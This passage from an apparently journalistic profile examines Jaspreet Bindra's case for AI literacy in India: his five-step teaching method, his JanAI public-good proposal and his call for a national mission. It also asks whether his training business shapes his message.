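This is plausible, but some of the fear is sensible. A lawyer who won't paste a client's papers into a free chatbot understands the tool quite well. An employee may also hesitate because the software could make her job unnecessary, a worry that Bindra's own forecast supports. He acknowledges other obstacles, such as the price of paid tools and the regulations that hold back banks and insurers.

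His remedy is AI literacy. He distinguishes it from training, which shows people which menu to click in one product, and compares it to knowing the grammar of a language, which lets a person read any novel in it. He and Magazine teach it in five steps. Users first have AI take in and summarise information ("reads"), then create text or video ("writes"), analyse material ("adds") and develop ideas ("thinks"). In the last step, they direct agents to carry out tasks ("does"). Bindra argues that spending on AI will fail without these skills. In the transcript, he cites an MIT study as finding that 95 per cent of generative AI startups do not scale. The 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project was about companies' pilot projects, not startups, so either he misspoke or the transcription software misheard him. The report also identified tools that do not learn from feedback as the main cause of failure,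 a problem better-educated users can't fix.

For everyone else he proposes JanAI. Indians already use digital payments and other public services without needing to know the technical names, and he would deliver AI the same way, as a public good inside applications on their own devices. Speech and translation would help people who do not read English. He admitted that he had never taught shopkeepers or rickshaw drivers directly and had "no idea" how well it would work.

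He also wants the government to treat AI as a national mission. Ranjan pointed out that an IndiaAI Mission already exists and that developing talent is one of its seven parts, but Bindra wants a bigger effort. His models are the Green Revolution in farming, the campaign against smoking, digital public infrastructure and population control, all of which he said had worked. Population control is an unfortunate choice, since officials pursuing it in the mid-1970s sterilised millions of people, many of them under coercion. Bindra also said that Indians' low concern about ethics had "perversely" helped the country's digital infrastructure succeed. A mission that measured success by the number of users could benefit from the same indifference, unless it taught people about AI's risks as seriously as it taught them to use the tools.

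### Does his business shape his message?

Bindra's account of the problem fits what he sells. If companies fail with AI because their staff are afraid or untrained, they need a firm like AI&Beyond. *India’s push to upskill workers for an AI-powered future* (Bundhun, 2026) reported that demand for AI training is booming in India. Bindra also uses some fear himself. In The Hans India's *AI for All*, an interview promoting AI&Beyond, he warned firms that AI was "no longer optional" and that those which did not adopt it risked being left behind. His slogan for workers, in RPSG Group's *Insights into AI and the Future of Work by Jaspreet Bindra* (2024), was that AI will not take your job "but the person using AI will", which offers reassurance about the technology and a reason to buy a course.

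But the slogan is common well beyond his business. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from the Indian government's policy think tank, includes much the same idea, which it presents as the less popular answer to fears of mass job loss. Bindra also made his course for the government free to learners, and he openly doubts the surveys that show heavy use of AI in India. His interest in spreading AI to the public is older than the company. Pratima H used the word JanAI in the headline of his Dataquest interview in November 2023, ten months before AI&Beyond opened.
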